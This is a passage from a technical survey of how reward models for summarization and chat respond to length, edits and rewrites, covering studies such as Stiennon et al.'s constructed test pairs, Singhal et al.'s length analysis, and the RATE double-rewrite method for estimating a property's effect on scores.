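where P is the probability that a labeler prefers the summary from policy A to the one from policy B, and a is a constant for each policy. Setting the length term to zero gives the preference expected at equal length. This lowered the trained 6.7-billion-parameter policy's win rate over reference summaries by about 5 points, to about 65%. The correction may go too far, because it also takes away credit for any coverage that the extra words provided.

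A single coefficient for length can also hide a lot of variation. When labelers rated news summaries on the 7-point scale, reference summaries scored 0.14 points higher for each extra 100 characters. Summaries from the trained 6.7-billion-parameter policy, which were only a little over half as long, scored 0.87 points higher for each extra 100 characters. Extra length seems to have mattered more where summaries were short.

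Labelers' choices may also depend on which summary they see first and on how the two summaries are related. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) fits a more detailed model to the choices in the data that OpenAI released, with 92,842 training and 84,625 validation comparisons. In this model, each summary has a hidden quality that varies around an average for its source. The probability that a labeler prefers one summary depends on the gap in quality, how sharply that labeler discriminates, and a constant for being shown first. The gap is also multiplied by a factor that depends on whether the two summaries come from one policy, two versions of a model, different model families, or people. If that factor varies much, agreement rates from same-policy pairs may not hold for other pairs. The model describes labelers' choices, so a researcher would have to fit it separately to reward scores.

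### Breaking the link between summary and source

Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, found a way to separate length from quality without measuring quality. They studied 14 automatic summary metrics, including ROUGE, on news articles, how-to articles and Reddit posts with TL;DRs. Length and quality are as hard to tell apart in these metrics' scores as in the scores of reward models trained on human choices.

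They first compared summaries only within groups whose source texts and reference summaries had similar lengths. Most metrics still gave longer summaries higher scores. They then randomly paired each summary with a reference for a different text. In these pairs, a long summary was no more likely than a short one to match its reference, so any remaining advantage for long summaries came from the metric's response to length.

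The effect is measured as the change in score, on a scale of 0 to 100, when a summary moves up ten percentiles in length. For ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, the change was 0.72 on news before shuffling and 0.46 after. On Reddit posts it was 0.32 before and 0.30 after, so nearly all of the effect there was unrelated to quality. With BERTScore, which compares texts by their internal representations in a language model, longer summaries scored lower after shuffling on all three datasets. The ROUGE result also suggests that some of the reward model's agreement with ROUGE on TL;DR may be agreement with length, since on the two imitation policies the summary with the higher ROUGE score was also the longer one about 59% and 60% of the time.

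A researcher could run the same shuffle on a reward model by scoring long and short summaries of other posts against a single post. None of the summaries would cover that post, so coverage couldn't explain a higher score for the long ones. But the training data included no mismatched summaries, so the model's scores for them may not reflect how it scores ordinary ones.

### Length in reward models for questions and dialogue

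Outputs grow longer when researchers train a policy on reward. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of length and reward, traced most of this growth to the reward models. Researchers had previously attributed it mostly to the training algorithm. The study used 7-billion-parameter models and three datasets, none of which contained summaries. The correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT (human choices between long answers to open questions), 0.55 on Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and 0.67 on RLCD (machine-made preferences in dialogue).

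They then grouped outputs from before and after training by length, in 20-token ranges, and measured how much the score rose within each group. On WebGPT the average score rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 within groups, so about 2% of the gain was independent of length. The share was 27% for dialogue and 53% for Stack, where the outputs were already close to the length limit and could not get much longer.

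Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with one that depends on length alone,

r = 1 − | length / L − 1 |,

which is highest when an output has the target length L. Language models acting as judges compared the resulting policies with the policy before training:

| Dataset | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight untrained outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
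| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The judges may favor length, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. That can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight outputs from the original policy were longer than the length-trained policy's outputs but did worse. The researchers suspect that the length-trained policy wrote more descriptive text because it was penalized for straying from the original policy, and padding and repetition would have increased that penalty. The equal win rates make a policy's win rate poor evidence that its reward model measured anything besides length, though they don't prove that the learned rewards measured only length.

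The researchers also balanced the training pairs so that the preferred answers were not longer on average than the rejected ones. On WebGPT, the correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. In dialogue, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so the length imbalance in the pairs can't be the main reason longer replies scored higher there.

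Reward models for TL;DR show a weaker correlation between score and length. They agree with the length rule 54% to 60% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 if differences in score and length follow a normal distribution. Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT policy went from 100 tokens per answer to 230, but TL;DR summaries can't reach either length because they are limited to 48 tokens.

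### Regressing chat scores on many features

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, applied regression to many properties at once, again for chat. They call the result the "feature imprint". Their data were 160,800 pairs of conversations from an Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked each conversation for the presence or absence of 19 features, of which two (helpfulness and harmlessness) were intended and 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were not. The researchers then fitted

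r(i, t) = α(i) + Σ β(k) · f(k, t) + error,

where f(k, t) is 1 if text t has feature k and 0 otherwise, and β(k) is the difference in score that goes with the feature when the others stay the same. The constant α(i) is specific to the prompt. It absorbs the part of the score that training on pairs leaves undetermined, so the coefficients reflect differences between answers to the same prompt. The researchers removed any feature with a variance inflation factor above 5.

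They fitted this equation to two small open reward models with 435 million parameters each. The earlier model was trained on three datasets, including OpenAI's summary comparisons, and the later one on those plus the Anthropic pairs. The harmlessness coefficient rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the eloquence coefficient fell from 1.40 to 0.81. For comparison, the later model's scores range from −8.5 to 6.2.

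The change between the two models is more convincing than any single coefficient. Both regressions use the same texts and marks, so the features overlap in the same way in both, and something in how the scores depend on the text must have changed. The later model could still be responding to something that tends to accompany harmlessness and that none of the 19 features captures. Revel and colleagues found that some of the marks changed when a different language model did the marking. In 73% of pairs, the marks for the two intended features, helpfulness and harmlessness, favored neither answer. Because the regression has a separate constant for each prompt, these pairs contribute almost nothing to the coefficients for those features, which must come largely from the remaining 27%. Summary comparisons helped to train both models, but the regression used only conversations, so it doesn't show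 what either model rewards in a summary.

### A reward computed from named properties

Regression estimates the role of named properties after training. A reward model can also be built so that only those properties affect its score. Nath, Siledar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF* for opinion summaries, which condense many customers' reviews of a product into one text. They worked with experts from an e-commerce company to choose seven desirable properties: coverage of the product's aspects, coverage of opinions, faithfulness to opinions, relevance, conciseness, correct language, and freedom from hallucination (statements that the reviews don't support). Mistral-7B, an open language model, rates each summary from 0 to 5 on every property, and a small neural network turns the seven ratings into a score.

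The researchers trained only this small network, on 940 choices by people who had worked on opinion summarization. They then measured each property's influence by nudging its rating up and down while holding the other six fixed:

influence(k) = Σ [ f(x with x(k) + δ) − f(x with x(k) − δ) ] / 2δ.

Here f is the small network, x is a set of seven ratings, δ is 0.1, and the sum runs over many possible sets of ratings. Each term approximates the slope of the score with respect to one rating. Hallucination had the most influence, but opinion faithfulness and aspect coverage also had a lot. This agrees with the people who made the choices, who said hallucination was their main reason for rejecting a summary. False statements had mattered much less in the crowd-worker study by Hosking and colleagues, so the results may depend heavily on who judges the summaries.

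Preferred summaries had higher average ratings than rejected ones on all seven properties. The gap was 1.20 points for hallucination (where a high rating means few unsupported statements) and 1.18 for correct language, so the averages alone would not have singled out hallucination. Changing one rating slightly at a time separates the two, because it changes the network's input directly and doesn't require summaries that differ in only one property. But the result depends on which sets of ratings go into the sum. Some combinations, such as full relevance with no coverage at all, may rarely occur in real summaries, and 940 choices would then give little evidence of how the network should score them. The formula also lets positive and negative slopes cancel, so a property that raises the score in some summaries and lowers it in others could appear to have no influence.

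This design needs far fewer human choices than a network that reads the text, and anyone can compute how the score responds to each rating. On one set of Amazon reviews, a policy trained on this reward got an average hallucination rating of 4.07, compared with 3.09 for a policy trained on the plain average of the seven ratings. This suggests that the learned weights made a difference.

But the model can't reward any quality that the experts failed to name, except through its effect on one of the seven ratings. It is also unclear what influences Mistral's ratings. As evidence that the ratings work, Nath and colleagues point out that preferred summaries were rated higher on every property, but the same pattern would appear if one overall judgment of each summary determined all seven ratings. Length could also affect the ratings. The preferred summaries averaged 85 words and the rejected ones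 67, which Nath and colleagues attribute to the preferred ones containing more detail from the reviews. If Mistral tends to rate longer summaries higher for coverage whether or not they cover more, the score will rise with length, even though length is not among the seven properties.

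## Testing the model on hand-edited summaries

Nath and colleagues could nudge one rating at a time because their score depends on only seven numbers. A reward model that reads text has no such short list of inputs, but a researcher can still change a summary in a known way and see what happens to its score. For a summary y of post x and an edited version y′, the effect of the edit is

r(x, y′) − r(x, y).

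Both versions summarize the same post, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the constant that training leaves undetermined. A trained reward model also gives the same text the same score every time, so the difference is exactly the edit's effect on this summary's score, which correlations can't measure. We still don't know which of the edit's changes to the text moved the score, or whether a similar edit would have the same effect on other summaries.

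### Edits meant as improvements

Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve TL;DR summaries with minimal edits. The originals were either reference summaries or summaries from models trained only to imitate them. Different labelers then compared each edited version with its original, without knowing which was which, and the two reward models scored the same pairs. All figures in the table are percentages.

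| Effect of the edit on length | Labelers preferred the edit | 1.3B model scored the edit higher | 6.7B model scored the edit higher | 1.3B model agreed with labeler | 6.7B model agreed with labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 76.2 | 63.6 | 66.0 | 62.1 | 65.5 |
| Longer | 88.6 | 86.8 | 89.2 | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| All edits | 85.6 | 81.2 | 83.7 | 75.4 | 76.7 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text shows the same pattern with slightly different figures, including the 62.6% and 76.4% for shortening edits mentioned earlier, and 82.8% (model) and 84.1% (labelers) for all edits.

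Over all edits, the larger model comes within two points of the labelers. That average hides a ten-point gap on shortening edits, because most of the edits made summaries longer. If s is the share that shortened the text, then

66.0 s + 89.2 (1 − s) = 83.7,

which gives s = 0.24. The labelers' column and the smaller model's column also give 24%. Had three quarters of the edits shortened the text instead of one quarter, the overall figures would have been about 72% for the model and 79% for labelers.

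The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored about two thirds of the shortened summaries higher than the originals, so it clearly responds to something besides length. A model that rewarded only length would have scored every shortened summary lower and every lengthened one higher.

Labelers' random errors made the length correlations hard to interpret, but they can't explain the gap on shortening edits. Without those errors, the labelers' 76.2% would be higher and the gap wider. Their 88.6% on lengthening edits would rise too. Because of that 88.6%, if labelers erred at the same rate on all edits, the rate was at most 11.4%. At that maximum, their shared preference would favor 84% of the shortening edits and all of the lengthening ones. The model would then fall short by 18 points on shortening edits and 11 on lengthening edits, so the asymmetry would be smaller but would not disappear.

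How much to trust the gap depends more on the number of edits. Stiennon and colleagues call the dataset small and give no error margins. Chance could easily produce a ten-point difference with 100 shortening edits, but almost certainly not with 1,000. The smaller model has a similar gap of 12.6 points, but it was tested on the same edits, so its result is little evidence that the gap would appear with a different set.

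The agreement figures also weaken the result for lengthening edits. The larger model scored 89.2% of these edits higher, and labelers preferred 88.6% of them. If the model and a labeler made unrelated choices at those rates, they would agree on 0.892 × 0.886 + 0.108 × 0.114, or 80%, of the pairs. They actually agreed on 80.2%, so the figures give no sign that the lengthening edits the model marked down were the ones labelers disliked. A model that almost always favored the longer version, with random exceptions, would produce much the same numbers. For shortening edits, unrelated choices would give 58% agreement, and the actual figure was 65.5%. These comparisons are approximate because the agreement figures leave out pairs on which the labeler was uncertain.

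The labelers' edits show that the model undervalues improvements made by cutting, but they don't show whether it rewards length or coverage, because an edit that shortens a summary also changes what the summary contains. For example, summary A of the flea post includes a false statement about Comfortis. An editor could delete the name, which removes the error but also a detail that matters in the post. Or the editor could add a clause explaining that Comfortis still works, which corrects the error and adds both words and coverage. If a model scored the deletion lower, it might be rewarding length, or it might be rewarding coverage without detecting that the deleted statement was false.

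### Seven small edits and their score changes

The percentages above show how often an edit raised the score, but not by how much. Stiennon and colleagues also list the score changes for seven edits. In one, the summary wrongly said that the writer no longer liked a girl, and a labeler corrected it. The score rose by 0.64. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeler would pick the corrected version σ(0.64), or 65%, of the time. In another, the labeler changed the person the writer was pining after from "a guy" to "my ex", and the score rose by 0.69, which corresponds to 67%. The largest rise among the seven was 1.0, or 73%, and the smallest was 0.52, or 63%.

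One improvement lowered the score. The writer had tried to show a friend a picture of a tarantula, and the friend smashed the writer's phone. The labeler changed the summary's ending from losing a good friend to losing a good phone. The score fell by 0.64, so the formula gives the improved version only a 35% chance of being preferred to the original. Pretraining may have led the network to favor "lost a good friend" because it is a much more common phrase, but a single example can't confirm that.

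Even when the model's score moved in the right direction, the change was modest. Labelers preferred the edited version in 85.6% of all pairs, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.8 points, well above any of the seven changes. Labelers may be less decisive about tiny edits than about larger ones, which would explain part of the difference. But reversing whether the writer likes the girl is a serious error in a 20-word summary, and someone who had read the post would presumably choose the correct version much more than 65% of the time.

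The researchers drew the seven examples at random from edits that had an edit distance below 5 and changed the score by more than 0.5 in either direction. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the other. An edit that fixed a serious error but barely changed the score would have been excluded. The examples show that changing a word or two can move the score noticeably, but not how often it does.

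### Summaries built to be worse

Labelers chose what to improve, so their edits mix many kinds of change. Stiennon and colleagues also built pairs of summaries to test for particular weaknesses. In each pair, they either made one summary worse on purpose or chose an alternative they expected to be worse. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each reward model scored the summary that was meant to be better higher than the other.

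| Supposed to be better | Supposed to be worse | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with the people's roles reversed | 93.1 | 97.4 |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences, shuffled | 68.1 | 75.5 |
| Three random sentences, in the post's order | Same sentences, shuffled | 60.8 | 76.1 |
| Post's title | Title of a random post | 97.4 | 98.5 |
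| Post's title | Title of a random post from the same forum | 98.8 | 97.2 |
| Post's title | Post's title written twice | 84.6 | 58.4 |
| Reference summary (r/tifu only) | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3 | 74.5 |
| Reference summary | First three sentences of the post | 63.0 | 56.4 |
| Reference summary | First two sentences of the post | 71.0 | 73.8 |
| Reference summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5 | 59.5 |

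Reversing roles leaves a summary's length, topic and vocabulary almost unchanged but makes it wrong about who did what. A model that only matched words between summary and post would prefer the original about 50% of the time, so 97.4% is a strong result. It may still overstate how well the model checks a summary against the post, because some reversed summaries sound odd whatever the post says. For example, if the original describes a boss who is angry because the writer missed a shift, the reversed version describes a writer who is angry because the boss missed a shift. The published results include no control for this, but a researcher could add one by scoring both versions against an unrelated post. If the original still scored higher, plausibility would account for at least part of the preference.

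Shuffling an extract's sentences preserves its length and individual facts but changes how easily a reader can follow events or tell whom a pronoun refers to. The larger model scored the unshuffled version higher in about three quarters of pairs, for both post openings and random sentences. The smaller model did noticeably worse on random sentences than on openings. ROUGE is largely insensitive to sentence order.

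The two tests with random titles check whether the score depends on the post at all. A model that ignored the post and scored each title alone would do no better than chance. Drawing the wrong title from the same forum makes the test harder, since both titles may then be about relationships, but accuracy hardly changed. However, a model could do well on both tests just by matching words, because its input contains the post's title as well as its text.

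Writing the title twice adds length but no information, so of the ten tests, this one best isolates a reward for length alone. The larger model scored the doubled title higher in 41.6% of pairs. The written criteria include concision, so repetition should count against a summary. But the percentages don't show how far apart the scores were, and many of these pairs may have been near-ties. The result also may not carry over to ordinary summaries. People and imitation models have little reason to write a title twice, so the training pairs probably contain few examples, and the model's scores for such text may be close to arbitrary. Arbitrary scores would matter mainly if a policy in training began to write such text because it scored well.

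The added question is a more realistic fault. People post on r/tifu to share embarrassing stories, not to ask for advice, so "What should I do?" adds a request that the poster didn't make. On the relationship forums that supply most of the data, a request for advice often belongs in the summary. The smaller model scored the version with the question higher in 65.7% of pairs, and the larger one did so in 25.5%. The smaller model probably learned to reward requests for advice in general, while the larger one learned, at least in part, to reward them where the poster asks for advice. The question also adds four words, so a reward for length could contribute to the higher scores. But the two models scored lengthening edits higher at nearly the same rate, so length can't explain the 40-point gap between them.

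The comparisons with extracted sentences do little to isolate what the model rewards, because sentences copied from a post differ from a reference summary in length, style, coverage, amount of copied text and often accuracy. Comparing extracts of the first two and first three sentences is more informative. Adding the third sentence raises the extract's win rate over the reference from 26.2% to 43.6% for the larger model and from 29.0% to 37.0% for the smaller one. The rise could reflect either the added length or the added information.

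Labelers did not judge these ten kinds of pairs, so the researchers' expectation of which summary is better replaces a labeler's choice. Hardly anyone would disagree with that expectation for shuffled sentences or reversed roles. It is less secure for reference summaries, because labelers often preferred a trained policy's summaries to them. The larger model scores three random sentences above the reference in 40.5% of pairs, and some of those choices may be correct, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them are.

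### What changes with size

The larger model did better on six of the ten tests and worse on four. Its largest gain was 40.2 points, on the added question, and its largest loss was 26.2 points, on the doubled title. Validation accuracy changes far less. Stiennon and colleagues found that it rises by about 1.8 percentage points with each doubling of model size, which implies a gain of roughly four points from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters. A developer who checked only validation accuracy would see that modest improvement and miss that the response to repetition had become much worse.

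The larger model gave references a smaller advantage over three sentences from the post, which partly fits the idea that a larger network learns finer distinctions but also rewards length more. The result for the added question does not fit, because the longer version did relatively worse under the larger model. Chance may also explain part of the difference between the two models. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model with between three and ten random seeds and kept the one that did best on held-out pairs, so the tests compare only one network of each size. Two networks with the same accuracy might differ considerably on text as unusual as a doubled title. Running the tests on all the seeds would show how much of the change comes from size.

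### Planted errors and natural ones

Role reversal is the only constructed test that plants a factual error in a summary. Later work on reward models for chat suggests that such tests are too easy. For the factual questions in the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025), the developers sampled some answers normally and others from models told to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers by accuracy, and the developers discarded around 30% of the items after Claude Sonnet 3.7 checked the sorting. Reward models had the most trouble when all the wrong answers came from normal sampling. This suggests that deliberate errors are easier to detect, perhaps because a model told to introduce a mistake writes something slightly odd. If the same is true of summaries, the 97.4% for reversed roles is weak evidence of how well the reward model detects errors that a summarizing model makes by itself.

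Reward models also have trouble with errors about sources outside artificial tests like these. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024) tested 45 reward models on answers written from retrieved documents. This task is closer to summarization than open-ended chat is, because the answer should follow a given text. The best model chose correctly 78.3% of the time, although reward models had exceeded 90% on general tasks. Accuracy was on average 10% lower in the part about detailed citations, where the errors can be subtle, than in the part about helpfulness.

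The closest recent test on summaries uses natural differences instead of edits. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) paired existing summaries that people had already rated, so that one criterion decides each pair. In the first type of pair, one summary is more faithful to its source. In the second, both are faithful and one is more complete. In the third, both are faithful and complete, and one is more concise. This keeps faithfulness from affecting the test of completeness, and both from affecting the test of concision. The texts include news, dialogues and meetings. The more faithful summaries averaged 97 tokens and the less faithful ones 91, so length alone does little to identify the better summary in those pairs. The more concise summaries averaged 77 tokens and the less concise ones 118.

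Xu and colleagues tested language models acting as judges, not reward models. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, later ran a reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, on a held-out part of the same benchmark. The model gave the higher score to the more faithful summary in 60.0% of pairs, to the more complete one in 46.0% and to the more concise one in 38.8%. Guessing would average 50% on all three.

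The test has too few pairs to establish that this model barely detects unfaithful summaries or that it favors wordy ones, though the percentages suggest both. They match 30 of 50, 23 of 50 and 19 of 49 pairs, and the 95% confidence intervals for faithfulness (46% to 72%) and concision (26% to 53%) both include 50%. The concision result points the same way as the labelers' shortening edits from 2020, where the better summary was also the shorter one. But Skywork's model is a general-purpose reward model with no special training on summary comparisons, so the similarity doesn't show that the two results have the same cause.

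How a system computes its score can also reverse the effect of length. Franzone and colleagues scored other language models by summing the log probabilities of the words in each answer, which generally favors short texts, as the log-probability rule did on TL;DR. Scored this way, Qwen3.5-9B picked the more concise summary in 92.6% of pairs but the more complete one in only 34.4%. Anyone who saw only the concision result would take it for good judgment.

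A judge can also make the correct choice for the wrong reason. In the original benchmark, Xu and colleagues showed judges each pair twice, in both orders, and counted a success only if the judge was right both times, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. OpenAI's o1, the best judge overall, reached 59.2% for faithfulness, 63.7% for completeness and 27.0% for concision on the summary pairs. For six models that gave explanations, the researchers had GPT-4o check whether the judge had used the right criterion. Counting only choices made for the right reason lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average across the benchmark, which also covers question answering. GPT-4o may have misread some explanations, and an explanation may not reflect what determined the choice. Still, a reward model that returns only a number could also choose correctly for the wrong reason, and it gives no explanation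 to check.

### Making an edit that changes one thing

A stronger test of factual accuracy would introduce several kinds of error separately. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) does this for summaries of how-to articles, though not to test reward models. It instructs a language model to introduce five kinds of error, each into one sentence at a time. For a predicate error, the language model identifies the subject, predicate and object of the main clause, then changes the predicate or the object so that the sentence contradicts the source. The other four kinds are errors about entities, errors about circumstances, errors in how statements are linked, and material added from outside the source. Testing a reward model on such a set could show that it penalizes a wrong person but not, say, a wrong date, a difference that a single figure for role reversal would hide.

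Testing the effect of length requires edits that change the number of words but leave the facts alone. *Information Satisfaction* (2026), a study of summary evaluation, has a language model make a summary about 50% longer without adding information, or about 50% shorter without removing any key information. Scoring such versions would help to decide whether the reward model responded to the labelers' cuts because of lost words or lost coverage. But the instructions also change style, asking for transitional phrases and more descriptive language in the longer version and simpler phrasing in the shorter one. If the longer version scored higher, its style might be the cause. Writing the edits by hand allows closer control but produces far fewer of them than machine rewriting can.

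Researchers also have to check that each edit made the intended change. A language model could do some of this checking, but *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) shows that its accuracy depends heavily on what it is given to read. On 310 news summaries, a model judging whether there were factual errors reached a balanced accuracy of 0.769 when it had the article. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on correct and incorrect items, so guessing gives 0.5.) Adding a human-written reference summary lowered this to 0.618, mostly because the judge began to flag correct sentences as errors. A reference summary contains only one acceptable selection of the article's facts. A researcher who wants to confirm that an edited summary is still accurate would therefore do better to give the judge the article without a reference summary, and should still expect many mistakes.

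Even perfectly controlled edits test only the properties someone thought of. None of the ten constructed tests from 2020 changes a number or a date, and none varies tone. The labelers' own improvements cover more kinds of faults, since nobody told them which ones to look for, but labelers can only fix what they notice. If most of them overlook an error when choosing between summaries, they probably won't correct it when editing either.

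## Machine rewrites and searches for high-scoring text

Editing summaries by hand is slow, and Stiennon and colleagues had only a small set of edits. A language model can now do the rewriting. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of having GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each at about $60. With that many pairs, a researcher can estimate how much a property changes the score on average. But a language model asked to change one property often changes others too, and the difference in score reflects all the changes together.

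### The average effect of a property

Imagine that every summary in a collection exists in two versions that differ only in whether they have some property, such as a formal tone. The average effect of the property is

average effect = E[ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) ],

where y₁ has the property, y₀ lacks it, and E is the average over the collection. One can also average only over the summaries that originally had the property, or only over those that lacked it, and the two results may differ.

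In practice, each summary exists in only one version, so comparing formal summaries with casual ones gives a correlation that other differences between them could explain. Having a language model write the missing version keeps the post and most of the facts the same, but the model may also make other changes. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos even when told to change nothing else. Reber and colleagues illustrate this with a film review that began with "It" and had typos added to 30% of its words. The review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to avoid beginning with a vowel but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Anyone who saw only those two scores would conclude that the reward model penalizes texts for beginning with a vowel.

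### Rewriting the rewrite

GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again. The typos did not come back, and the score stayed at −5.6. The two rewrites are equally clean, so the zero difference between their scores is a better estimate of the vowel's effect.

Reber and colleagues' method does this for every text. The researcher marks whether the text has the property, has the rewriter reverse it, has the same rewriter reverse it back, and scores the two rewrites. Write add(y) and remove(y) for rewrites that add or remove the property. For a text that lacks it, the estimated effect is

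d = r(x, add(y)) − r(x, remove(add(y))),

and for a text that has it,

d = r(x, add(remove(y))) − r(x, remove(y)).

The estimate of the average effect is the mean of d over all texts. The original's score appears in neither formula.

In an invented example, a reward model adds 0.2 points to a summary's score for a formal tone and subtracts 0.6 for typos. Of 100 summaries of one post, 50 are casual and have typos, and 50 are formal and have none. The rewriter is asked to change only the tone, but it always fixes typos too.

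| Original summary | Score of original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from original and first rewrite | Effect from the two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, with typos | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Formal, clean | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Comparing the two groups of originals gives an effect of 0.8 for formality. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives 0.5 on average, and comparing the two rewrites gives the true effect, 0.2. The first two estimates are too high because only the casual summaries have typos. If all 100 summaries had typos, comparing the originals with their first rewrites would overstate the effect in one group and understate it by the same amount in the other, so the average would be right.

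Reber and colleagues ran this kind of test on a real reward model by adding more and more typos to reviews that began with a vowel. The group comparison and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero. They also tested a classifier of positive sentiment in place of a reward model, since length should barely affect its output. As they made long reviews more likely to be positive, the group comparison showed a large effect of length, the single rewrite's estimate fell slightly below zero, and the double rewrite's estimate did not change.

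### When the side effects fail to cancel

The paper proves that, under two assumptions, the estimate is right on average and approaches the true effect as the number of texts grows. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must not depend on the property.

Either assumption could fail for the invented summaries. Suppose the rewriter adds a polite clause whenever it makes a summary formal and deletes the clause whenever it makes the summary casual. If the clause adds 0.3 points to the score, the method's estimate for formality is 0.5 instead of 0.2. Or suppose formality adds its 0.2 points only in text without typos. The double rewrite still gives 0.2, because neither rewrite has typos, but the true average effect on the original summaries is 0.1, because half of them do. The estimate therefore applies to cleaned-up summaries,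 which may differ from the ones Reddit users write.

Reber and colleagues used film reviews, long answers to questions and chat replies, but no summaries. On summaries, their method could test the effect of tone or hedging, as long as the facts and the length stay fixed. It might also separate the effect of length from that of coverage, depending on what the rewriter is given. If the rewriter is given only the summary and invents nothing, it can lengthen the text only by padding. Facts that it drops when shortening can't return when it lengthens the text again, so the two rewrites should contain the same facts. If the rewriter is also given the post, it can add true details, and the estimate then combines length with coverage. The difference between the two estimates would indicate how much of the reward for longer summaries is really for coverage. Someone would still have to check the facts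 in each pair, because a rewriter that shortens a padded summary may cut a fact and keep the padding.

For several leading chat reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller estimates for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than comparing groups did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the apparent bias toward length may be mainly an artifact of comparing groups. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still reports problems with length in five high-quality general-purpose reward models. The findings are compatible, since the effect of length can be smaller than people had thought and still be a fault.

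### Putting the same rewrites to people

Whether an effect is a fault depends on what people would choose. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) gave the same pairs of chat answers to reward models and to people. A language model rewrote GPT-4o's answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, with 100 questions for each property. Both answers in each pair were rewrites, as in the double-rewrite procedure. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork.

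Averaged over the five properties, the reward models' choices conflicted with the majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often, and the models conflicted with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, they conflicted with the majority on more than 50% of pairs, which is more than if they had chosen at random.

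The results for flattery show how similar rates of preference can hide disagreement on individual pairs. The models chose flattering answers nearly as often as people did, but disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the pairs. Since people chose the flattering answer about half the time, choosing independently of them would have produced about 50% disagreement. Some of the disagreement must come from the people, because a majority vote of three crowd workers is noisy.

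The rewrites also changed more than one property. In the paper's example of added length, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes one that mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol levels, which adds facts and jargon as well as words. If the second rewrite removes these additions, only the longer version contains them, and the procedure counts their effect as part of the effect of length.

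Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models turn such slight imbalances into strong preferences. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on new pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted property. Overall, the models' rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because they disagreed less about vagueness and jargon. The rate rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, two properties the models had not preferred too strongly before. The experiment shows that new data can change the models' preferences, but it doesn't establish that the original training data caused them.

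The questions came from chat and research settings, not from a summary dataset. Lists and flattery rarely appear in a 40-token summary, but jargon and vagueness do. A test of jargon could keep the facts and word count fixed. Vagueness is harder to isolate because replacing "her sister expects to be maid of honor" with "family expectations" also removes information, so a lower score might be a correct response to lost coverage. People's choices on the same pairs would help show whether the model reacts too strongly or too weakly.

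### Changes that reverse a choice

An accurate average effect may not explain why a reward model scored one text above another. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding which changes to a pair of answers would reverse the model's choice. The method uses 15 attributes, including correctness, clarity, relevance and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the relevant words, then rewrites the higher-scoring answer to make it worse or the lower-scoring one to make it better. A rewrite that reverses the choice is called a counterfactual. If the choice stays the same, the rewrite is called a semifactual, because it shows that the model would have chosen the same answer even if that attribute had been different.

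They tested this on conversations, with three small open reward models. Two of the models appear to be the pair that Revel and colleagues compared, so their training data probably included summary comparisons, but the test did not target summaries. The method found reversals in both directions (by worsening the better answer and by improving the worse one) for 69% of comparisons about harmlessness, 80% of those about helpfulness and 33% of those in a third dataset with much longer answers. Unguided rewrites by GPT-4o produced reversals in both directions for 22%, 21% and 4% respectively.

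For a request for information about the owner of a phone number, two reward models both scored an answer that withheld private information above one that tried to find it. The older model's choice reversed when the preferred answer was made less relevant, less assertive, less informative, less appropriate or less sensitive. The newer model, which had also been trained on pairs about harmlessness, reversed its choice only when the answer was made less sensitive or less informative. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the newer model chose on a sounder basis. They also found that the newer model sometimes scored an answer higher after a rewrite made it disrespectful, and that larger models, with 8 billion parameters, had similar faults.

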